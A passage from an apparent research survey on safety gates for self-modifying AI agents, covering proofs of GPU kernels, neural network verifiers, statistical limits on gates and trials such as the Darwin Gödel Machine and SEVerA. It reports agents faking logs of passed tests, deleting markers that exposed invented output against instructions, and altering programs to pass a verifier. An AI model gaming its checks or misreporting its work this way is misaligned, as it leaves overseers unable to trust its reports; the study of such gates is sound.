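Whether a proof succeeded also depended on how the code was written. The GLM models proved a matrix-vector kernel in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, but not the version in the higher-level language CUDA, whose loop contained more synchronization steps. The PTX version was also 1.8 times faster.

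On ten kernels adapted from widely used software, LARK proved nine and refused one because of a data race. In that kernel, a thread reads a cell that another thread may be writing, then discards the value. The race cannot affect the output, so refusing the kernel would be a mistake for a gate that only had to preserve results.

LARK's theorem does not cover everything a gate would need. LARK models memory as unlimited, so a kernel that also wrote outside its assigned memory could still pass, and a gate would need a separate proof of memory safety. LARK also refuses kernels that use asynchronous operations or the bf16 number format, both common in current AI software. Finally, an AI agent translates the PyTorch reference into Lean. The researchers test this translation but do not prove it correct, so a gate could not let the proposer write it.

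### Rounding

Both Volta and LARK treat numbers as exact, but real kernels use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. As a result, the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) equals 0. The second sum loses the 1 because the nearest number the format can represent to −99,999,999 is −100,000,000.

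Driscoll and colleagues observe that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, since most optimizations reorder the arithmetic to divide it among threads. A gate that required identical results would therefore reject most useful speedups. A gate could instead require a proof that the results differ only slightly, but contrived inputs often make the worst-case difference too large to be informative. Zhang, Nie and colleagues prove equivalence in exact arithmetic and use tests to check the rounding. This catches errors in the algorithm, but a kernel that loses accuracy on untested inputs can still pass.

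In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) required identical floating-point results. Language models wrote CUDA kernels for 30 problems, with up to five attempts at each. Lean checked that each kernel was equivalent to the reference, and a second verifier checked for memory-safety errors and data races.

| Model | Equivalence proved | Safety proved | Both proved |
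|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Browne and colleagues did not aim for fast kernels. Their specification for matrix multiplication fixes the order in which the kernel adds the products, which rules out the reordering that most optimizations need. The Lean proofs cover a version of each kernel that runs one step at a time, so the translation from CUDA is part of the trusted base.

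One problem required a kernel to replace negative numbers with 0. Claude's first version returned 0 if `y < 0` and `y` otherwise. Floating-point arithmetic has a separate negative zero, which is not less than zero, so this version returned negative zero where the reference returned ordinary zero. The checker rejected it, which was correct under the specification, though few users would care about the difference. Another version tested `y <= 0` and agreed with the reference on every input, but the checker rejected it because its automatic methods could not prove the agreement. This was a missed-safe case, and Claude needed one more attempt to find a version that passed.

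A tolerance also lets differences accumulate over a series of rewrites, which exact refinement does not. If every version refines its predecessor, the last version refines the first, however long the series. But if each version's outputs may differ from its predecessor's by up to 0.001, they may differ from the original's by up to 1 after a thousand rewrites. A gate that allows rounding differences should therefore compare every version with the same fixed reference.

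### How much room faithfulness leaves

A gate that requires refinement of the old version lets an agent become faster or cheaper to run, but it also preserves the agent's mistakes. A Rust translation that correctly handled the text of 2³² + 3 characters would have failed R2C2's check, since the C program uses only three of them. The direct softmax formula also fails in 32-bit arithmetic on the list 100, 0. It computes e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to represent, and returns an error value instead of a share close to 1. FlashAttention's formula gives the right answer, so a gate that required identical floating-point results would reject it.

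Refinement allows repairs where the old behavior was undefined, as when variant C replaces variant A. To allow other changes, the designers have to loosen the specification. Suppose an agent has a tool that lists all files containing a given word, and the first version lists them alphabetically. A new version that lists files as it finds them would be faster, but it does not refine the old one. If the specification requires only that the tool list every matching file once, in any order, both versions refine it.

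The gate must then compare each version with the specification, not with its predecessor, because refinement can only remove choices. Once the gate has adopted a version that uses alphabetical order, every later version that refines it must use alphabetical order too, even though the specification allows any order. Comparing with the specification keeps that choice open, but someone has to write the specification, and every freedom it grants could be used to leak information, as in Chlipala's example of the email server.

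New abilities, such as the line-viewing command, are harder to accommodate. If the old tool answered unrecognized commands with an error message, refinement requires the new tool to do the same. The designers could declare the result of an unrecognized command undefined. The gate would then accept the line-viewing command, but it would also accept a version that deleted the file when given that command. To accept the first and reject the second, the gate needs a safety property that does not come from the old code.

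## Changes to learned weights

The gates described so far examine code, but code determines only a small part of what an agent built around a language model does. The model is a neural network, and the program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. The model's answers depend on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Further training can change the agent's response to every request without changing any source code, so a gate that examined only code would have no code change to reject.

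Some proofs about code hold for any weights. The proof that the line-viewing tool stays inside its buffer covers every request a model could make, so it would still hold after any amount of retraining. But it doesn't cover which files the agent views or what it does with them, which depend on the weights. To gate a change to the weights, a verifier has to analyze the network itself.

### Intervals in a two-neuron network

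A typical neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. It outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. Here is a network with one input, two such neurons and one output:

```
h1 = max(0, x + 1)
h2 = max(0, x)
y  = h1 - h2
```

Suppose `y` is the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one, so the network is right whenever `y` is positive. The specification requires it to stay right if a disturbance moves the input by up to ε from `x = 2`. Researchers call this property *local robustness*. *Interval bound propagation* checks it by applying interval analysis to one layer after another:

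| ε | Range of `x` | Range of `h1` | Range of `h2` | Range for `y` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | proved |
| 0.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 | −0.2 to 2.2 | unknown |

The lower limit for `y` is the lowest `h1` minus the highest `h2`, which is 2.4 − 2.6 = −0.2 in the second row. Yet the network is right in both cases, because `y` is exactly 1 whenever `x` is at least 0. The analysis does not record that both neurons depend on the same `x`, just as it did not link `i` and `k` in variant C of the bounds check.

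### Branch and bound

When a branch-and-bound verifier cannot settle a problem, it divides the problem into smaller ones. If it splits the range 1.4 to 2.6 at 2, interval analysis finds that `y` lies between 0.4 and 1.6 in each half, which proves the property.

Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so their verifiers usually split on neurons rather than inputs. In one case the neuron's sum is negative and it outputs 0, and in the other it passes the sum on unchanged. The neuron is linear within each case, which makes exact calculation easier, but *n* neurons whose case is undecided can produce 2ⁿ combinations.

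The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also uses better bounds than intervals. It keeps a formula for each neuron, so in the example it would record `h1 = x + 1` and `h2 = x` and calculate that `y` is 1 without splitting. If a neuron's sum could be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the tightest result. It processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

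Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because a network of this kind always finishes after a fixed number of steps. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, branch and bound would settle every case, so an "unknown" usually means that time ran out.

### The 2026 competition

An annual competition compares neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 58.8 percent of the properties, refuted 35.0 percent and left 6.2 percent without a correct verdict.

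| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | 100 to 138 million | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

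The missed-safe rate is 9.5 percent if all 209 unresolved properties hold and zero if none do. Neither this range nor the unknown rate would apply to other networks. Nearly a third of the cases concern classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those, which lowers the unknown rate. But several benchmarks raise it by leaving out cases that a simple method can prove.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of the properties to be verified allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, and α,β-CROWN left 38.5 percent of their cases unresolved. Language models are also transformers, with billions of parameters. The competition's language benchmark avoids this difficulty because the tools verify only a small classifier, which receives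 each sentence as 30 numbers produced by a language model.

These tools also fall short of what a conservative gate needs. The competition does not require them to supply checkable proofs, and its organizers usually do not know the right answers. A report that a property holds therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases where they could find counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a mistake. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although the networks run with rounding. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

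The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases without a recorded error. Its developers built it with Claude Code in two months. AI can therefore speed up work on verifiers too, but until verifiers built this way produce checkable proofs, all of their new code would be part of a gate's trusted base.

### Training networks that a verifier can judge

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. *Certified training* also calculates and reduces the highest loss that the verifier's bounds allow. In the two-neuron example, it would favor weights that produce 1 without subtracting one large number from another.

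*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares the main methods of certified training. One of the best, MTL-IBP, minimizes a weighted average of the worst-case loss according to interval bounds and the loss on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered. Interval bounds are loose, but methods that train with them currently achieve the best results.

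The competition report includes certified accuracy figures for recent networks trained with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no permitted disturbance changes the answer. The tests allow every pixel to change by up to 1, 2 or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict after 1,000 seconds |
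|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and conventionally trained classifiers have long labeled more than 95 percent of them correctly. Networks that are provably robust to changes of 2 steps are therefore more than ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, and at 8 steps the gap is nearly 40 points. The need for proof doesn't explain the whole gap, because the most accurate conventional classifiers are usually larger, and training a network to resist attacks lowers its accuracy even without any attempt at proof.

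A gate that compared certified accuracy would choose the standard network over the wider one, although the wider one is more accurate and may also be more robust. α,β-CROWN proves fewer images robust for the wider network and runs out of time more than twice as often. If every undecided image were robust, the wider network's robust accuracy would be 74.6 percent and the standard network's 72.6 percent.

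Kaulen and colleagues found that careful tuning improved results for small disturbances, in one case raising both ordinary and certified accuracy by about two percentage points. For disturbances of 8 steps, progress has stalled, and methods from 2019 and 2020 remain competitive. Published figures are somewhat too high because researchers often choose their settings using the final test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images to choose settings, the results were worse in every comparison.

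For one method, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours and left the set of best networks unchanged. A shorter limit would help a gate, but a self-modifying agent would still need new proofs after every change to its weights. Those proofs would show only that small disturbances to particular inputs do not change its answers.

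### Gates that estimate whether a change is safe

A gate that needs less computation could measure a few features of a weight change, such as the average size of the new weights, and use statistics to predict whether the change is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits* and a companion paper, both by Arsenios Scrivens (March 2026), argue that such gates must eventually fail.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* sets two conditions for a gate that accepts or rejects each change in an endless series. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step *n*, and TPRₙ the chance that it accepts a safe one. First, the δₙ must have a finite sum, which leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Second, the TPRₙ must sum to infinity, so that the agent never stops adopting safe changes. Safe changes count toward the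 second condition whether or not they improve the agent.

The main theorem links the two rates. For each possible reading *x* of the features, let *P*(*x*) be its probability among unsafe changes and *R*(*x*) the number of times likelier it is among safe ones. The gate accepts some set of readings, and TPR is the sum of *R*(*x*)*P*(*x*) over that set. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives for any α greater than 1:

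TPR ≤ (Σ *R*(*x*)^α *P*(*x*))^(1/α) × (Σ *P*(*x*))^(1 − 1/α)

The first sum runs over all readings, so the first factor, *C*, does not depend on the gate. The second sum covers only the accepted readings, so it equals δ. With β = 1 − 1/α, this gives TPR ≤ *C*δ^β.

Suppose the readings for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width with centers one standard deviation apart. For α = 2, *C* is about 1.65 and β is 1/2. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can then accept at most 0.17 percent of safe ones.

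If δₙ falls as 1/*n*², its total is finite. With α = 3, the bound on TPRₙ then falls as 1/*n*^(4/3), and its total is finite too. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average, however long the agent ran. The same argument works for every schedule 1/*n*^*p* with *p* greater than 1. It fails for some slower schedules, such as 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²), and *Information-Theoretic Limits* concedes that the best possible classifier can then meet both conditions.

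A second theorem gives the exact limit for a fixed number of steps. With the same bell curves, a million steps and a total risk of 1, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes. The paper compares this with 500,000 for a sound verifier.

The 500,000 figure assumes that the verifier accepts half of all changes, which is possible only if the proposer makes them small enough. The 87 depends on how well the features separate safe from unsafe changes. If the centers were five standard deviations apart instead of one, the same formula would give almost 600,000. However, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three simulated control tasks. At 0.09, the limit is fewer than two accepted changes in a million steps.

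Scrivens also tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. One classifier accepted 37 percent of the unsafe changes and 42 percent of the safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network that had labeled all its training examples correctly still accepted more than 50 unsafe changes in later tests.

The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that no set of readings occurs only among safe changes. This is plausible if the gate reads only a few summary features, but it is false if the gate reads all the weights and small enough changes to a safe network are always safe. That gate could accept exactly those small changes and never accept an unsafe one. The sound alternative that Scrivens proposes does this, so its advantage comes from having a known region that contains no unsafe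 changes.

### A ball of safe weights

Suppose the robot's current path stays at least a distance *m* from every obstacle, and a change of length *d* to the weights moves the path by at most *L* × *d*. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. Any change shorter than *m*/*L* moves the path by less than *m*, so the robot still misses every obstacle. These safe weights form a ball of radius *m*/*L* around the current ones. The gate only has to measure the length of a change, which takes about 0.01 milliseconds, while a full simulation takes 410 milliseconds.

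The guarantee covers only journeys on a fixed list of starting points and targets, which had 100 entries in the first experiment.

The robot's network has 240 parameters. Its margin was 0.326 and *L* was 44.57, which gives a radius of 0.0073. The original proposer changed each weight at random by about 0.01. Over 240 weights, these changes have a length of about 0.01 × √240 = 0.155, which is 21 times the radius, and fewer than one in a million would fall within it. About 19 percent of the changes were safe, so the missed-safe rate was practically 100 percent. In a comparison at this scale, the ball accepted no changes, while a gate that ran the full simulations accepted 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones.

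Scrivens then reduced the average change per weight to 0.00033, about a thirtieth of the original, and the typical length of a change fell to 0.005. With changes this small, the gate accepted all 500 it received, and none were unsafe.

Random steps of that size accomplish little, so another experiment used optimization to search for the best weights inside a ball with a radius of about 0.04, more than five times that of the first ball. Over five runs, the robot's score rose by 2.95 percent on average. The search stopped near the ball's edge, so a single ball left room for only a small improvement.

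The radius of 0.0073 was also not a proved bound, because Scrivens had estimated *L* by trying 300 changes and multiplying the largest effect per unit of length by 2.5. The paper also derives *L* analytically for networks of seven sizes, which gives much smaller balls. The last column below shows the average change per weight that just fits in the ball, calculated by dividing the analytical radius by the square root of the number of parameters.

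| Parameters | Radius with sampled *L* | Radius with analytical *L* | Change per weight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.063 | 0.0090 | 0.001 |
| 240 | 0.026 | 0.0021 | 0.00014 |
| 2,688 | 0.035 | 0.00017 | 0.000003 |
| 17,408 | 0.024 | 0.00003 | 0.0000002 |

The provable radius shrinks by a factor of about 70 as the number of parameters grows from 240 to 17,408. Scrivens reports a milder trend, in which the usable change per weight falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. But that calculation uses the sampled radii, which at 17,408 parameters allow changes more than 700 times as long as the provable radius.

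Designers can allow larger changes by restricting which weights may change. In the 240-parameter network, some parameters control only how quickly each neuron reacts. If the proposer changes only those, the radius is 37 times larger, although this figure also comes from sampling.

### Moving the ball

When the search reaches the edge of a ball, the system can run the full simulations on the new weights, measure the new margin and draw another ball around those weights. Scrivens calls this chaining and tested it with ten balls in a row. The gains in the table are averages over five runs, while the margins and radii come from a single run of each task.

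| Task | Gain | Margin, first and last ball | Radius, first and last ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 10.4% | 0.357, 0.050 | 0.050, 0.007 |
| Reaching with a jointed arm | 4.31 points | 2.88, 5.61 | 0.074, 0.780 |
| Same arm with forbidden zones | 3.21 points | 0.046, 0.001 | 0.084, 0.005 |

Chaining raised the robot's gain from about 3 percent to 10 percent, but it used up most of the safety margin. The best routes run close to obstacles, so each improvement brought the robot closer to an obstacle and left a smaller ball for the next search. With the forbidden zones, the arm's score stopped rising after about six balls, when the margin was almost gone. In both tasks, optimization moved the system towards weights where the gate could verify only smaller and smaller changes.

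The arm without forbidden zones did the opposite, but its safety rule required only that its average score stay above −20, so a better score meant a larger margin by definition. This result provides little evidence about tasks in which safety and performance conflict.

The chains relied on sampled values of *L*. In one of the five runs with forbidden zones, the gate accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. A correct *L* and an accurate margin would have prevented this, but using a provable *L* would make the balls much smaller.

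### Trials on language models

Both papers also apply the method to language models using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The values of *L* in these trials were estimates.

For GPT-2, with 147,456 trainable weights, *Information-Theoretic Limits* counts a change as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stays below twice its value after training. The estimated *L* gave a radius of about 97, so large that Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the trained weights. All 50 random changes tested inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it.

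The estimate of *L* was based on slopes in 100 random directions and multiplied by five for safety, but *L* must be at least as large as the steepest slope in any direction. For small changes to 147,456 weights, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1/√147,456, or 1/384, of that maximum. Even the steepest of 100 random directions would probably fall short by a factor of more than 100, so multiplying by five is not enough. Random test changes would not reveal the problem, but an optimizer searches for steep directions and could find one that exceeds the estimate.

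The larger trial used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, 1.26 million of them in the trainable addition. The estimated radius was 0.011. Scrivens ran 200 training steps. Of these, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed no further check. The other 42 each triggered a safety test and a new ball, and the model passed every test. Altogether the weights moved 234 times the radius.

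The safety test consisted of ten hostile prompts. A ball can only extend what is already known about its center, which here was how the model had answered those prompts. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final version did not count as safe. A conservative gate would have kept the last version that passed.

*Information-Theoretic Limits* derives a formula for *L* in language models of this type. For a network with Qwen's dimensions, the formula gives a radius of about 0.0001 per layer, enough for two or three training steps. An agent that relied on this bound would have to re-establish its safety every few steps, and nobody yet knows how to prove a language model safe.

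## Trials of self-modifying agents behind a gate

Scrivens tested gates on changes to a model's weights. Many current self-modifying agents instead rewrite the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. Several research groups have tested automatic rules for deciding which of these rewrites to keep.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proofs of the original Gödel machine with benchmark tests. The agent may change any of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The language model, the benchmark, the archive of earlier versions and the rule for choosing which version to modify next stay fixed.

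Zhang and colleagues use a lenient gate, with only ten tasks to check that a new version can still edit code. Versions that pass then attempt 50 more tasks, and the strongest attempt another 140. Versions with low scores stay in the archive, but the system is less likely to build on them. Each of the 80 rounds produced one new version, so at most 80 could pass.

Two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A stricter gate that required every change to raise the score would have rejected both and ended the line that led to the best agent. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the archive and always modified the latest working version, the agent improved less.

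The system raised the agent's score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original language model, the first version of the agent solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench and the best version solved 59.5 percent.

The agent also defeated a check on its own outputs. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports that the agent sometimes faked a log showing that its tests had passed when it had never run them. It later treated the log as evidence that its code worked. The researchers then asked the system to reduce this behavior. They had added markers to the output of real tools so that a scoring function could detect invented output. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade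 this. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

The agent could alter the markers, so the proposer could edit part of the trusted base. The designers could have moved the code that adds the markers outside the agent. A gate could also have required a proof that every tool still adds them.

Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have changed other parts of the design, but none brings back the requirement of proof. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure that writes the modifications editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring a version's clade, meaning the version and its descendants. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also improves the evaluator that scores the agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen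 hypothesis* (2026), the evaluator stays fixed during each phase, and a new one can replace it only at a checkpoint and only if it does better on trusted examples. The system then deletes the old evaluator's scores.

### Contracts on model calls

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program verifier while building agents. A language model called the planner writes an agent as a program in Dafny. The program may call other language models or small neural networks, and training may adjust their weights. The planner, the specification, the scoring rule and a library of ordinary functions stay fixed.

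Dafny cannot predict what a language model will output. SEVerA therefore gives each model call a *contract*, a condition on the output that a program can test. Each call then works as follows:

1. The model produces an output, and SEVerA tests it against the contract.
2. If the output breaks the contract, the model tries again with a list of the conditions that failed. It has five attempts in all.
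3. If every attempt fails, a fallback program that uses no model supplies the output. Dafny has already proved that the fallback meets the contract.

The result meets the contract whatever the model's weights are, so later training cannot invalidate the proof. Dafny then uses the contracts to prove that the whole agent meets the specification.

In one test, the agent is a formula that must fit noisy data generated from √(1.23*x*). The specification requires the formula to be at least *x*^0.8 when *x* is between 0 and 1, and at least √*x* when *x* is larger. One candidate was the line *ax* + *b*, where small networks choose *a* and *b* and contracts keep both between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because the contracts allow *a* = *b* = 0, which would make the line too low. The line would meet the specification with *a* = *b* = 1, but SEVerA requires a proof for every setting that training might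 produce.

Another candidate was *a* × *x*^*d*, with *a* between 1 and 1.5 and *d* between 0.5 and 0.8. For *x* up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so *x*^*d* is at least *x*^0.8. For larger *x*, *x*^*d* is at least *x*^0.5, or √*x*. Multiplying by *a* cannot make the result smaller, so the formula passes for every allowed *a* and *d*. Training then set *a* = 1.11 and *d* = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

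Dafny's checks have a time limit, and SEVerA treats a timeout as a failure. It therefore does not distinguish "unknown" from "shown unsafe", and returns the error to the planner. Within ten attempts, the planner found a verified agent for 33 of 35 formula-fitting problems and for every task of the other kinds. These figures count tasks rather than proposals, so they do not show what share of proposals were "unknown".

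Banerjee and colleagues also ran the system without verification. The table compares the two versions on two sets of Dafny programs and two customer-service tests. In the Dafny tasks, the agent must add annotations that let Dafny verify the program, without changing the program itself. In the customer-service tasks, every action must follow company policy, for example on refunds.

| Task | Score, unverified | Violations, unverified | Score, verified | Fallback used |
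|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 84.8% | 5.1% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 79.2% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Retail service | 49.4% | 10.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline service | 44.7% | 25.5% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

The verified agents committed no violations and scored higher on all four tests. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the removal of shortcuts, which forces the planner to look for better strategies. On HumanEvalDafny, 88.9 percent of the unverified agent's programs passed the verifier, but some passed only because the agent had altered them. Excluding those programs lowers its score to 84.8 percent, compared with 97.0 percent for the verified agent, and accounts for about a third of the gap between them.

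Much of the rest seems to come from the error messages. When Banerjee and colleagues let the model retry without the list of failed conditions, the score on HumanEvalDafny fell from 97.0 to 88.8 percent. In the customer-service tests, the unverified version's planner had not seen the policy specification, so the comparison measures the combined effect of refusing bad outputs and explaining the rules. An ungated agent that received the same explanations might close part of the gap.

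The fallback contributed little to the scores. Used alone, it solved about 5 percent of the customer-service tasks. It was used often in the airline test, a kind of run-time loss that the rate of "unknown" verdicts does not measure. The airline test also had only 38 tasks, of which the verified agent solved 20 and the unverified agent solved 17.

SEVerA shows that proof requirements need not reduce performance when the specification rules out ways of cheating on the task. A rule unrelated to the task, such as a ban on network access, would be less likely to help. SEVerA's planner never rewrites itself, so the trial does not cover a long series of self-modifications.

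Restrictions can also help an agent by preventing it from fitting its data too closely. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyzes an agent that adopts any change it can prove will raise its utility. If utility rewards flexible models as well as a close fit to past data, the agent can keep adding flexibility until what it learns no longer holds for new data. The proofs are valid, but the utility function is a bad specification. In a small numerical experiment, an agent whose gate capped flexibility and required a clear gain on separate data made a few early changes and then stopped. It ended with a lower error on test data than the agents that kept changing.

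### Proof agents that cannot edit their examiner

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar evolutionary method to agents that prove mathematical theorems in Lean. An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and proof workflow, and the code that proposes these changes. The language model, the proof checker, the scoring code and the rules for choosing problems are outside the workspace it can edit.

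Lean checks the agent's theorems but not its code. To enter the evaluation, a new version only has to run and return output in the right format. Its own reports of success do not count. The fixed runtime rechecks every proof and rejects placeholders that would let Lean skip a step, as well as commands that could replace the theorem with an unrelated one. The agent's code runs on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime rejects or reverses any change to protected files. The marker check in the Darwin Gödel Machine lacked this separation.

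The experiment ran for 15 generations and admitted up to three new versions in each. The original agent solved 12.7 percent of 244 held-out problems, and the best version solved 45.1 percent. During this run, the system replaced any problem that every version had solved, and the new problems became harder as the agents improved. When Li and colleagues used a fixed set of problems instead, the best version they tested solved 32.0 percent. The 45.1 and 32.0 percent results each come from a single run. A hand-designed system with a different language model solves 99.2 percent of the same problems.

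Even with reliable scoring, one selected version from generation 9 solved only 11.9 percent of the held-out problems, fewer than the original agent.

The fixed runtime also hindered one line of development. A version that tried to divide theorems into smaller lemmas relied on starting extra processes, which the runtime forbids. Its successor removed that machinery and solved only 13.2 percent of its training problems. Other versions later divided theorems without extra processes and still performed worse than simpler designs that repaired whole proofs, so the ban may have made little difference.

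### Statistical certificates

SEA (Sengupta, 2026, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*) uses statistical evidence to decide which changes to adopt. The base model stays fixed, but the system may change the agent's prompts, tools and limits on its work, and a set of preferences over short strategy instructions.

To judge a change to the prompts or tools, SEA's gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the average difference in their scores. It then subtracts an allowance for how the change may alter the situations the agent meets. If the result is above a small negative tolerance, the gate adopts the change. Otherwise it keeps the old version and can return "no solution found", a statistical counterpart to "unknown".

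An ordinary significance test becomes unreliable if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops at a favorable moment. SEA uses limits that remain valid however often the gate checks. It also has to control the risk over an endless series of changes, so it sets a total error budget δ₀ and gives the *k*th decision that draws on it the share

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × *k* × ln²(*k* + 1)).

These shares add up to δ₀. If δ₀ is 5 percent, the first decision receives about 3.1 percent, the tenth 0.026 percent and the hundredth 0.0007 percent, so later changes need stronger evidence.

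Such a certificate covers average performance on tasks like the ones in the sample, with a stated chance of being wrong, whereas a safety proof covers every input in its model. If a patch deleted a file on one request in 10,000, a test of 52 requests would miss the fault more than 99 percent of the time. But a statistical test can assess whether a patch makes an agent better, a claim that usually cannot be stated precisely enough to prove.

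Certifying a modest improvement takes many tasks. If the difference in score on each task lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower limit on the true average difference √(2 ln(1/δ)/*n*) below the observed average after *n* tasks, where δ is the allowed chance of error. With δ at 5 percent and 52 tasks, that margin is 0.34, so the new version would have to lead by 34 percentage points to be certified. Certifying a lead of ten points would take about 600 tasks. Sharper tests can need fewer, but a gate that makes many decisions must use a smaller δ for each one to limit its overall chance of error, which increases the number of tasks needed.

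Sengupta tested SEA on 52 SWE-bench tasks against a control version whose added mechanisms did nothing. With GLM 5.2, SEA solved 28 tasks and the control solved 24. With a GPT model, SEA solved 34 and the control solved 29. These gains are not evidence for the gate on changes to prompts and tools, because Sengupta left it out of the live runs to save time. Other parts of the system were active, including one in which a model writes tests from the bug description to guide the agent's repair. Each figure comes from a single run. Sengupta also leaves open whether the combined statistical guarantees still hold when the agent generates the changes and the data itself.

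A simpler gate in SEA did reject a plausible repair. About half of the edits proposed by a group of models could not be applied, and the models seemed to have copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines into their edits. SEA tried removing the signs from 34 failed edits, but none became usable, so the gate rejected the repair. The main cause of the failures was that the edits searched for code that an earlier patch had already replaced.

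### A gate that always returned the same score

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (October 2026), Wang and Qi reported a gate that had stopped responding to the property it was supposed to measure. Their company's platform uses records of an agent's work to improve the agent. Before the platform trains a model on these records, a language model scores them for diversity, with instructions to lower the score if a few starting tasks supply most of the examples.

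Wang and Qi varied this imbalance over four levels and ran the gate ten times at each. It returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, and again when they removed every mention of imbalance from the instructions. No error message had appeared, and the platform's operators had assumed the gate worked because it always produced a score. Wang and Qi call this *silent gate collapse*. It occurred in 9 of the 37 configurations they tested, always with the smallest of three judge models. On the same inputs, both larger models responded to the imbalance.

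They recommend two tests that take little effort. One is to delete the property the gate is supposed to measure and see whether the score changes. The other is to confirm that the settings the gate relies on have taken effect, since three of theirs had not. Replacing the vague instruction with an exact rule also helped. When they told the model to give a score of at most 0.10 if one starting task supplied more than half of the examples, it did so in all 30 matched runs. With the original wording, it never gave a score that low.

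Wang and Qi measure a gate's strength by correlating its verdicts with those of a trusted reference. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a gate that always gives the same verdict scores 0. On airline-service tasks, a language model acting as judge scored 0.70. It accepted 10 percent of the failed attempts and rejected 21 percent of the successful ones.

The platform does not adopt a change automatically if nobody has measured the gate's strength or if no copy of the old version exists. Saved copies proved necessary because restoring a stored prompt returned an agent to its earlier behavior, but asking a model to write a reversal did not. Even a perfect reversal leaves some effects in place, since the changes altered the outcome of 17 percent of tasks beyond ordinary variation while they were active.

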